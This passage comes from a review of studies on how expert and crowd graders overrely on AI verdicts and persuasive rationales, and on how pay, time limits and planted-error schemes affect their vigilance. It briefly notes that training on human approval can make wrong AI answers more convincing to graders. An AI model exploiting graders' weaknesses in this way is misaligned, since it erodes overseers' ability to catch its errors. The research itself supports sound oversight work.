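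Reasoning without a verdict did not significantly reduce accuracy when the assistant was wrong. To accept a wrong answer, raters may need both a verdict and reasons that make it feel safe. A confidence score seemed to have a similar effect to reasons, because raters who saw a wrong verdict with a confidence score were also significantly less accurate than unassisted raters. Offering extra pay for accuracy did not remove the problem.

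More text did not necessarily mean more overreliance. One group was given two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, about twice as much text as any other group. These raters did no worse than unassisted raters when the assistant's verdict was wrong, and no better when it was right. They may have ignored the text, as the researchers suggest, or the opposing arguments may have cancelled each other out. Crowdworkers who saw both sides in the study by Palod and colleagues seemed to benefit, but the groups in that study were also small.

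In a later round, more practiced raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences without help, up from 67.3% among unassisted raters in the earlier round. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with a confidence score reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. An assistant that is wrong on four sentences in ten is less useful to people who are already good at the task. The result is a reason not to assume that skilled graders can safely ignore a persuasive assistant, although the paper does not report this round's figures separately for right and wrong verdicts.

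The experiment provides limited evidence about expert graders because the raters had no special training in fact-checking, and the reasoning came from a second AI system rather than from the answer under review. Graders might be more suspicious of a model's defence of its own answer. The experiment would be easy to repeat with experts, who could grade answers with the model's evidence, with its reasoning, or with neither.

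### Problems that graders can't solve

Experts also miss errors in material that humans have written. Experts had reviewed FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, before Epoch AI issued a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from specialists in many fields, have found errors that expert reviewers had let through.

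These audits show that expert review can miss many errors, but they don't show why. A reviewer may have found the author's solution convincing, or may have lacked the time or knowledge to work through the problem. Nobody compared reviewers who saw a solution with reviewers who saw only the final answer, so the audits don't measure how much the explanations affected reviewers' judgments.

Experts did much better in a study where they knew the problem unusually well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original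 papers graded the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both. A second model, with different supporting software, failed in the same ways.

Few graders could have been better qualified than these authors, who had already worked on the same question and could compare the agents' approach with their own. A complete, professional-looking paper did not persuade them. However, two rejections of poor work don't show how they would treat a subtle error in an otherwise good paper. They also don't show whether the authors would accept a good AI paper, so the rejections could reflect either an ability to tell good papers from bad or a high threshold for accepting any paper. Authors may also be harder on work that competes with their own.

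This method works only if humans have already solved the problem. Otherwise, graders have no solution to compare with the model's and have to rely mainly on the model's own argument. Their relative expertise is then lower, even though their qualifications have not changed.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this changes the effect of explanations. Suppose an expert never accepts a wrong answer to a question they can solve, but on questions they can't solve, they accept 50% of wrong answers without a rationale and 65% with one.

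| Share of questions the expert can solve | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with rationale | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| 20% | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

The expert is equally persuadable in both rows, but the explanation effect is four times as large in the second because the questions are harder. An experiment that gives experts familiar cases could therefore find a small effect and still be weak evidence of how the same experts would grade a model's hardest work.

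Real experts don't divide questions so neatly, but there are signs of the same problem in practice. In GDPval, graders agreed with one another most about the weakest models, whose work they could easily tell from a professional's. This is partly because any two graders will agree about work that always loses. In the fact-checking study, the AI system alone judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, while individual raters without help judged 75.1% correctly. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert answers for testing such methods to become harder to get.

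The risk is greatest where developers train a model on these grades, since training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. On harder problems, graders are then less able to check answers independently, even as the model gets better at arguing for them. A grader who can't solve the problem may still be able to test parts of the answer, for example by running code, checking a cited source or looking for a counterexample. The fact-checking experiment offers some support for that approach, because raters judged better when they had quotations to check and weren't shown a verdict.

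## How experts judge long or detailed human arguments

Researchers have isolated the effect of length by padding human-written text without improving it, which few AI experiments have done as well. Machine-learning researchers gave padded peer reviews higher scores than the originals. Physicians judged a pair of symptoms more likely than one of the two alone. But adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations did not make them more appealing to neuroscientists. These studies are only indirect evidence about AI rationales, but they help show when experts' knowledge is likely to protect them.

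### Padded peer reviews

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to the 2022 NeurIPS conference and wrote a longer version of each by hand. They repeated section headings as introductory sentences, restated the summary in other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755, but the longer versions contained no new criticism or evidence.

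The evaluators were 334 reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. All 458 had handled other papers at the conference, and the researchers matched them to papers close to their own published work. Each evaluator received a paper and, at random, either the original or the padded version of one review of it. They scored the review on a seven-point scale without being told that the experiment was about length. According to the journal version, *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025), the evaluators were unpaid volunteers.

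The padding added nothing to the reviews, but padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. For a random pair of scores on the two versions of the same review, the padded version would score higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 60% to 69%). If the scores followed a normal curve, that would be a substantial shift of about half a standard deviation.

Evaluators also said how far they agreed with four statements about the review, on five-point scales. The padding raised agreement with all of them:

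| Statement about the review | Rise with padding |
|---|---|
| It covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| It gives authors constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Its evaluations are well supported | 0.31 |
| It shows an adequate understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

The rise in coverage scores is the easiest to excuse, because a review that spells out its ratings in words may look more complete. The belief that the padded reviews supported their evaluations better is harder to defend. It is also the closest to the worry about AI rationales, since a grader who makes the same mistake would think an answer better justified because its explanation is longer.

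It is unclear whether seniority reduced the effect of the padding. The padding raised meta-reviewers' scores by 0.39 points and reviewers' scores by 0.58, but chance could easily produce the gap between the two groups. The experiment included no lay people, so it can't show whether length affects researchers less than it affects others.

The study also used only ten reviews, so another set might give a different result, and the published interval doesn't include that uncertainty. Nothing depended on the scores, so evaluators may have read less carefully than they would when choosing award winners. They also hadn't reviewed the paper themselves. Someone who had would know which problems a good review should mention, and might notice that the padded version still missed them. Goldberg and colleagues couldn't test those reviewers because they had already seen the original reviews.

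People who know a paper well can still be strongly biased when they judge reviews of it. In a separate analysis, authors rated the reviews of their own papers. The researchers compared 418 pairs of ratings, each pair from one author who had rated both a review recommending acceptance and a review recommending rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other evaluators had thought them about equally good. Authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher, more than twice the effect of padding. This bias may not apply to AI grading, because authors have a stake in the verdict that a hired grader lacks.

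### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked participants to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations included added material that sounded scientific but explained nothing. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and circuitry in the frontal lobe.

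The experiments covered 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the experiments as showing that the irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts'. The experts even found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

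The expert sample was small. Each expert saw explanations either with or without neuroscience, which left about 24 people in each group, so the study could have missed a modest boost to bad explanations. But the experts' lower ratings for good explanations with added neuroscience suggest that they recognized the addition as irrelevant and marked it down. Taking a class in the subject apparently wasn't enough for students to do the same.

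Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested the effects of length and neuroscience separately with 322 people. Participants found explanations more satisfying when they were longer and when they included neuroscience, and each factor had its own effect. The novices in the 2008 study may therefore have responded to both length and neuroscience.

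Later evidence partly supports the expert result. Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online study of 430 participants, ranging from people without a high-school diploma to 84 people with a doctorate or academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert participants (p < 0.001 for the interaction with expertise). The study tested for a trend across six levels of education, so it doesn't establish that the effect was zero in the most expert group. General education could also explain part of the trend.

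In the same study, the more expert participants were less swayed by the added text, but they were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Participants at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, though only slightly. Perhaps the task required little knowledge of neuroscience, since anyone can notice when an explanation only repeats the finding.

Väth and colleagues had also used the curse-of-knowledge example for years in a lecture for biology and biochemistry undergraduates. The average ratings from 887 students, on a scale from −2 to 2, were:

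| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

These students weren't neuroscientists, but they also rated the good explanation lower when it included neuroscience. Adding neuroscience cut the gap between the ratings of good and bad explanations from 0.87 points to 0.21, so it mainly made the two harder to tell apart, unlike the rationales in most of the crowd experiments. But the classroom figures come from a single example and varied a lot from year to year. The online study, which used 18 examples, found no significant narrowing of the gap.

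The effect may be small even among lay people, which would leave little for expertise to remove. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments in which neuroscience had only a mild effect on lay people's ratings. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce a related effect, in which people find an explanation more appealing when it includes irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology.

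### Details that make a prognosis seem likelier

Irrelevant neuroscience is something a neuroscientist can dismiss. In medicine, a detail can be perfectly sensible and still lead an expert astray. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this with the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed description more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. The rule it breaks is:

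P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

B occurs whenever A and B both occur, so adding A can't make the description more probable.

The participants were 103 internists, 37 taking a postgraduate course at Harvard and 66 practising at the New England Medical Center. One problem described a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung after gall bladder surgery. The physicians ranked six possibilities by how likely she was to experience them. One was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with such a clot. Another was partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such problems, physicians ranked the pair as more likely than the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time on average, and at least 73% of the time on each problem.

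Misreading doesn't seem to explain the result. The ranking would make sense if physicians had taken "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis without shortness of breath. But the instructions said that the patient could have several of the conditions, and when Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood a listed symptom, 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. Another 24 physicians discussed their errors in a group. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they didn't defend their answers.

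Medical knowledge may have contributed to the mistake. A separate group of 32 physicians ranked the symptoms by how typical they were of the condition, and those rankings almost matched the rankings by probability, with correlations above 0.95. A physician knows that shortness of breath fits a clot in the lung, so the pair looks more like a real case, while someone who didn't know this would have had less reason to prefer it. The study shows that physicians' expertise didn't prevent the error, but it can't show whether they did worse than lay people, because no lay group was given the medical problems.

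Professional forecasters made a similar error when each saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The invasion gave forecasters a plausible cause for the break, and they rated the longer scenario more than three times as likely even though it required more to happen.

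Training in statistics helped, but only when the question made the relevant rule easy to see. In the best-known problem, participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. When the two statements appeared among six others, 85% of doctoral students in decision science wrongly ranked the second as more likely, almost as many as the 89% of undergraduates with no statistical training. When participants rated just the two statements, 82% of untrained undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. The error also became much less common when the question asked for numbers of people instead of probabilities.

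### How mathematicians check proofs

Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, even though a proof seems to be the best case for expert checking because a reader can in principle test every step. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially, although the mathematics was far below the level of their own work. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

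Readers who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because a reader who rejects a proof can point to a particular step, while one who accepts it might still have missed something. If graders of AI answers behave the same way, it would be a good idea to get a second opinion when a grader accepts an answer with low confidence.

The disagreement may reflect different standards as much as missed errors. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. They also recognized that colleagues might judge the unusual arguments differently. Their agreement on the typical proofs is weak evidence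 of how often mathematicians catch a false step, because those proofs were valid and a grader who accepted everything would have approved them too.

Mathematicians also consider who wrote an argument. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments that supposedly came from either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. They judged the same argument differently depending on its supposed author. For example, they might see a missing step as a harmless omission by a colleague but as a gap in a student's understanding. It is unclear whether graders would treat an AI system more like a colleague or a student, and this may change as the systems improve.

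None of these studies varied a proof's length, so they can't show whether longer proofs are more convincing. But like the physicians' disagreements over HealthBench, they suggest that experts may not agree on a verdict that could be used to count errors, even for an elementary proof.

### When knowledge helps

The added text swayed the machine-learning researchers but not the neuroscientists, probably because the two additions required different judgments. The sentence about the frontal lobe was presented as an explanation, and a neuroscientist knows that naming a brain region doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know. The pasted abstract made the review look fuller without adding a new claim that an expert could refute.

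Any careful reader could have seen that the review was repeating itself. Evaluators may have skimmed, or they may have noticed the repetition and still given credit for apparent effort. Tversky and Kahneman's interviews make the second explanation more plausible. When people saw only the two statements about Linda, they generally noticed that one included the other, but those without statistical training didn't see why that should decide which was more probable. Evaluators could likewise notice that text is redundant without deciding that it should count for nothing.

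Treating length as a sign of quality can also be reasonable. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study of journal articles, which found that articles with longer reviews tended to be cited more later. A human reviewer who writes 755 words has usually spent more time than one who writes 268, and may well have found more to say. Experts could have learned this association by reading many reviews. If so, practice would strengthen their preference for length.

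The physicians faced a different problem, because the added symptom was a real and relevant feature of the disease. They could use their medical knowledge to confirm that the symptom fitted, but they needed a rule of probability to see that a description with more details is less likely to be true, and the question didn't prompt them to use that rule. Similarly, Kayser and colleagues found that accurate details made a wrong AI diagnosis from a chest X-ray more appealing to clinicians. An expert who checks a rationale one claim at a time may find every claim correct and become more confident in a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

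### From human arguments to AI rationales

These experiments measured satisfaction, perceived quality or probability, not acceptance of wrong answers. The padded reviews had no correct version to compare with, so a higher score is evidence that length affects impressions, but not that it leads experts to approve errors. A grader who thinks a long answer is somewhat better written may still mark it wrong. The results are more relevant to grading in which experts rate or rank overall quality, and they are consistent with the preference for longer answers among annotators of AI output.

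Length is also a worse sign of effort when an AI system wrote the text, because the system can produce 700 words almost as easily as 200. Experts who know this may discount length, which the NeurIPS evaluators had no reason to do. That could be one reason the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed about as many wrong diagnoses with long reasoning as with short answers. But experts who are used to treating length as a sign of effort in human writing might keep doing so with AI text, even if they know it no longer applies.

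The padding also differs in content from an AI rationale, which usually makes specific claims about the case. Those claims can persuade a grader but also give them something to check. The padding was a pasted abstract and made no such claims, so its effect could be larger or smaller than that of a real rationale of the same length.

The conjunction fallacy also applies to only part of a rationale. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rationale makes five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is only 59%, so a grader who has to approve the reasoning as a whole should become more cautious as the list grows. But the answer may still be right if one of the claims is false, and sound evidence can properly make the answer more credible. A grader is therefore not irrational just because a detailed rationale raised their confidence in the answer. They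 make an error when they become more confident because of details that fit a different answer equally well, as a fever might fit either of two infections.

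## Experiments on time limits and pay

Crowdworkers accepted fewer wrong AI answers when they earned more for being right, and accepted more when a timer was running. Bigger rewards made people spend longer on a task, but this helped little when they had no good way to spot an error. None of these experiments randomized pay or time among professional annotators or expert graders, so applying the results to those groups mostly requires reasoning about how they would weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

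### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice, though researchers often attribute it to trust in the AI or to mental shortcuts. A person who sees an AI's answer can accept it without effort, or make the effort to check it or work out the answer alone. People weigh that effort against what a right answer is worth to them. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

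In these experiments, 731 people from Prolific had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were when working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could find the mistake.

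| Study | What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of maze; highlighted route or none | 340 | Without a route, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted route reduced this only in large mazes. |
| 2 | Highlighted or written route | 340, half of them from study 1 | People accepted fewer wrong answers with the highlighted route, in medium and large mazes. |
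| 3 | How obvious the error was | 286, mostly from studies 1 and 2 | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall. |
| 4 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze | 114 | People accepted fewer wrong answers with the larger bonus. |
| 5 | Choice between more money and an explanation | 76 | People gave up more money for explanations in harder mazes, and for highlighted routes over written ones. |

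Adding the written route to the AI's suggestion made no detectable difference. The route was too laborious to help, but it didn't make wrong answers more convincing. Because a list of moves has no argument or confident tone, this result is better evidence about the effort of checking than about persuasion. The zero in study 3 comes from only 15 people.

In study 4, each participant did half the mazes for a small bonus and half for one 50 times larger. The larger bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), while the highlighted route reduced it by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). Making the answer easy to check seems to have reduced overreliance more than raising the bonus did. The bonus analysis combined participants with and without the highlighted route, so it doesn't show whether money changes the effect of explanations.

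These explanations were also unusually helpful because a wrong route always contained a visible error, whereas an AI's rationale for a wrong diagnosis may contain no false statement. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they used ideal explanations and a low-stakes, game-like task. In their pilots, even details such as a progress bar affected the results.

### When a check is worth the effort

A simple rule captures the cost-benefit account, although the researchers don't state it in this form. An evaluator who would otherwise accept an answer should check its rationale when:

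p × q × B > c(L)

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking reveals the error, B is what catching an error is worth to the evaluator, and c(L) is the cost of checking a rationale of length L.

Suppose that p is 0.1, q is 0.6 and B is $10. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 = $0.60, or 36 seconds of work for an evaluator whose time is worth $60 an hour. If the evaluator reads 240 words a minute, they can read 144 words in that time. That is enough to read the short answers in Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment but not the step-by-step reasoning.

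A longer explanation can also make checking more worthwhile if it adds a claim that the evaluator can test. Such a claim raises q, the chance of finding an error, as well as c(L), the effort of checking. Extra words that only repeat the conclusion raise c(L) without changing q.

A rationale can also change the evaluator's estimate of p before they check anything. If confident reasoning makes an answer seem 5% likely to be wrong instead of 10%, the check in the example is worth only 18 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust in the AI constant, so their maze experiments provide little evidence about this effect. But they cite a study in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. The crowd experiments also suggest that the effect matters, because rationales made people more likely to accept answers even when the rationales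 didn't help them tell right from wrong. If people had skipped the rationales, acceptance should have stayed the same.

Expertise should raise q, because an expert recognizes more errors, and lower c(L), because an expert knows which claims to check first. But an expert's time usually costs more. The next table uses invented figures, with p at 0.1 and B at $10 throughout.

| Evaluator | q | Value of checking | Value of an hour | Time worth spending | Time needed | Worth checking? |
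|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 0.2 | $0.20 | $15 | 48 seconds | 120 seconds | No |
| Expert in their own field | 0.6 | $0.60 | $60 | 36 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Expert outside their field | 0.2 | $0.20 | $60 | 12 seconds | 120 seconds | No |

Experts outside their field have even less reason to check an answer than laypeople do. This is another reason to look at relative expertise instead of qualifications.

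### How the form of payment matters

The rule depends on how much catching an error is worth to the evaluator, which can be far less than it is worth to the company. A missed error might spoil a training set without any consequence for the evaluator. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues also see existing incentives as a cause of overreliance on AI advice.

Graders who are paid per item lose income when they spend longer checking. A grader who earns $2 for a two-minute item gives up 60 cents by spending another 36 seconds on it. Unless someone rewards caught errors, the only reasons to spend that time are professional pride, interest in the work or fear of losing the contract.

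Graders paid by the hour lose no income by spending the same 36 seconds on checking, though it takes effort and is perhaps boring. Hourly pay therefore removes the financial penalty for checking but doesn't reward it. A quota brings back a penalty, because time spent on one item leaves less for the others. A strict time limit can make checking impossible. A grader who has only three minutes for an answer, as Google's contractors sometimes did, can't complete a four-minute check, whatever the bonus.

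Audits increase B, but often by less than one might expect from the penalty. Suppose an employer re-examines 5% of judgments and deducts $20 for each missed error. A missed error then costs the grader $1 on average, so the check in the example is worth 6 cents, or less than four seconds of the grader's time. The deduction would have to be $200 to bring B back to $10.

### More effort without better judgment

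In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied both pay and time. They asked 302 people on Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants made a first judgment, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their minds. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and a third saw a justification of under 50 words that ChatGPT had been asked to write for that verdict. ChatGPT could justify either verdict on the same review.

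Each participant judged eight reviews under each of these conditions:

- a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer
- the same bonus, with a deduction of $0.80 for each wrong answer
- the $0.50 bonus, but only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

The table compares the deduction and the time limit with the plain bonus. The third column covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, so a fall means more overreliance. The last column covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right.

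| Explanation | Condition | Kept own right answer | Switched to the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deduction | Down 6% | Little change |
| None | Time limit | Down | Little change |
| Highlighted words | Deduction | No change | Up |
| Highlighted words | Time limit | Down | Down |
| ChatGPT's justification | Deduction | Down 8% | Down 5% |
| ChatGPT's justification | Time limit | Down | Down |

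With the plain bonus, ChatGPT's justifications had helped people resist wrong advice and accept right advice. The deduction and the time limit cancelled that benefit. Haduong and Smith suggest that the deduction made people more sceptical of generic justifications. That could explain why people followed less of the right advice, but not why they also followed more of the wrong advice.

The differences between the explanation groups are uncertain. Each group had about 100 people, who saw four wrong verdicts in each condition. If they were right at first on about 55% of those reviews, each figure in the third column comes from roughly 220 judgments. A difference of 6 or 8 percentage points would then have a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The researchers' statistical models also don't test whether the effect of pressure depends on the type of explanation. There is stronger evidence that pressure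 lowers accuracy overall (p = 0.007), although the models treat the deduction and the time limit as steps on a single scale.

The deduction made people try harder, but their accuracy hardly changed. They took 40% longer over their first judgment and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice. The rule may explain why accuracy barely moved. The deduction increased B by raising the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. But people get only about 55% of these reviews right unaided, when guessing would get 50%. If q is close to zero, checking isn't useful even when B is large.

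Much larger rewards also did little to improve reasoning. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether money removes common errors, such as anchoring and ignoring how common something is. Their participants were 1,236 college students in Nairobi, and no AI was involved. The highest stakes were 100 times the standard ones and came to more than a month's income. At those stakes, students took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition. The money did not come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks.

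Higher pay would probably help most when evaluators have a way to find errors but aren't using it. For example, a programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up the case. The physicians who thought two symptoms together were more likely than one of them alone had overlooked a rule of probability, so they needed something other than higher pay. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, extra pay for accuracy did not remove overreliance. Palod and colleagues paid all their participants for accuracy, so their study can't show the effect of the payments.

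### Working against a timer

Haduong and Smith's participants rushed more than the time limit required. They had 30 seconds for each timed review but spent about 20, compared with about 30 when there was no limit. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied timers in more detail. People on Prolific chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short explanation naming an intermediate symptom that led to it. Some participants saw this advice with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. The timer was set to a suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could take longer.

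In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without a timer. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was not the best one.

| Experiment | When the AI's advice appeared | Overreliance, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the puzzle | 51% → 56% | 48 → 39 |
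| Second | With the puzzle | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 |
| Second | After the person's own answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 |

The 18-point rise in the second experiment is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but the 5-point rise in the first could be (p = 0.13). The first experiment may have understated the effect, because people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. Annotators who are used to quotas might also keep their habits after an employer gives them more time, but nobody in this experiment worked longer than 20 minutes.

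Some of this overreliance was fairly harmless. In half of the cases where the AI did not recommend the best medicine, its recommendation was still an acceptable treatment, and a person in a hurry might reasonably settle for it. Average scores with the advice shown first fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. Swaroop and colleagues also did not test showing the AI's answer alone, so the timer may have made people more willing to follow the answer with or without an explanation.

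The effect of time pressure on graders depends on whether they form their own answer before seeing the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time to revise their answer after seeing the AI's usually relied on the AI less, presumably because keeping their own answer was the quickest option. For a grader who sees the AI's answer first and has none of their own, the quickest option is often to accept it.

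Lane and colleagues' experiment suggests that a rationale can sway experts during rapid screening, but the researchers didn't vary how much time the screeners had.

### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

If an AI is almost always right, careful checking almost never finds a mistake. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the result the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. An organization may then rationally limit its use of AI, go without human oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

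Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general proof. In their model, a worker who puts in effort e catches an AI error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses it. If the employer pays R for every correct answer, the worker chooses the effort that maximizes:

R × [1 − p × (1 − q(e))] − c(e)

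The worker stops adding effort when a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error that comes from slightly more effort, and c′(e) is the extra cost of that effort. If p halves, the employer has to double R to keep effort the same.

The earlier illustration shows how quickly this becomes unaffordable. If a check costs the evaluator 60 cents and finds 60% of errors, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least:

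| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Bonus needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

The employer would pay this bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every answer is correct whether or not anyone checks it. Yin and colleagues prove that no formula can solve this problem if it bases pay only on accuracy. A cleverer formula might make the cost grow more slowly, but the cost still has no upper limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks and ordinary test questions with known answers don't help either, because a worker who accepts everything will pass almost all of them.

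Their solution is for the employer to plant errors in a small share of the AI's answers and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The planted share then replaces p in the rule. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of $20 justifies the same 60-cent check, since 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.60. The bonuses therefore cost the employer an average of $0.60 per item, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own.

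Planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to spot them and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. To test whether workers can resist a persuasive rationale, the employer would also need a convincing argument for each planted wrong answer. A grader who only marks answers right or wrong could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the scheme would also have to penalize workers for rejecting correct answers.

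The paradox applies best to routine work that AI systems seldom get wrong. On the hardest problems, AI systems make more errors, and the main obstacle may be that graders can't find them. Paying graders to be more vigilant would then achieve little, for the same reason it achieved little with the hotel reviews.

### What is known about professionals

The maze, hotel review and alien experiments used crowdworkers, and Enke and colleagues tested students. The contract results are mathematical arguments about workers who maximize their own payoff and know how often the AI is wrong.

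One experiment with professionals is relevant to the paradox, though it varied the quality of the AI rather than pay or time. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, the study's hypothesis was that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort of their own, which is close to the rule. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither isolates the effect of explanations.

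Some evidence also suggests that lack of time stops clinicians from using explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Relying on validation would be a sensible way to save effort when treating patients, but it doesn't help with grading, where the evaluator has to judge the particular answer.

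Professionals may have stronger reasons than crowdworkers to avoid mistakes, including their reputation and the welfare of patients or clients. Those reasons are weaker when professionals grade AI output, since a wrong grade harms no patient directly and often nobody will trace it to them. A radiologist who is careful in the clinic could therefore be less careful as a grader. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study were in a similar position, although they had no time limit.

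A direct test would randomly assign professional graders to different pay rates or time limits and have them grade the same mix of correct and wrong answers, with or without a rationale. If rationales raised acceptance of wrong answers mainly among hurried or badly paid graders, employers could reduce the problem by allowing more time or raising pay. If the increase were just as large among well-paid graders with ample time, the more likely cause would be that rationales made wrong answers seem more believable, or that graders lacked the knowledge to find the errors.

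## Experiments on repeated exposure and feedback

With practice, people learned to distrust a bad AI assistant only when they found out which of its answers were wrong. Without that feedback, they accepted wrong answers about as often as before, or more often. These experiments lasted about an hour at most, but professional annotators may read thousands of rationales.

### Two predictions about practice

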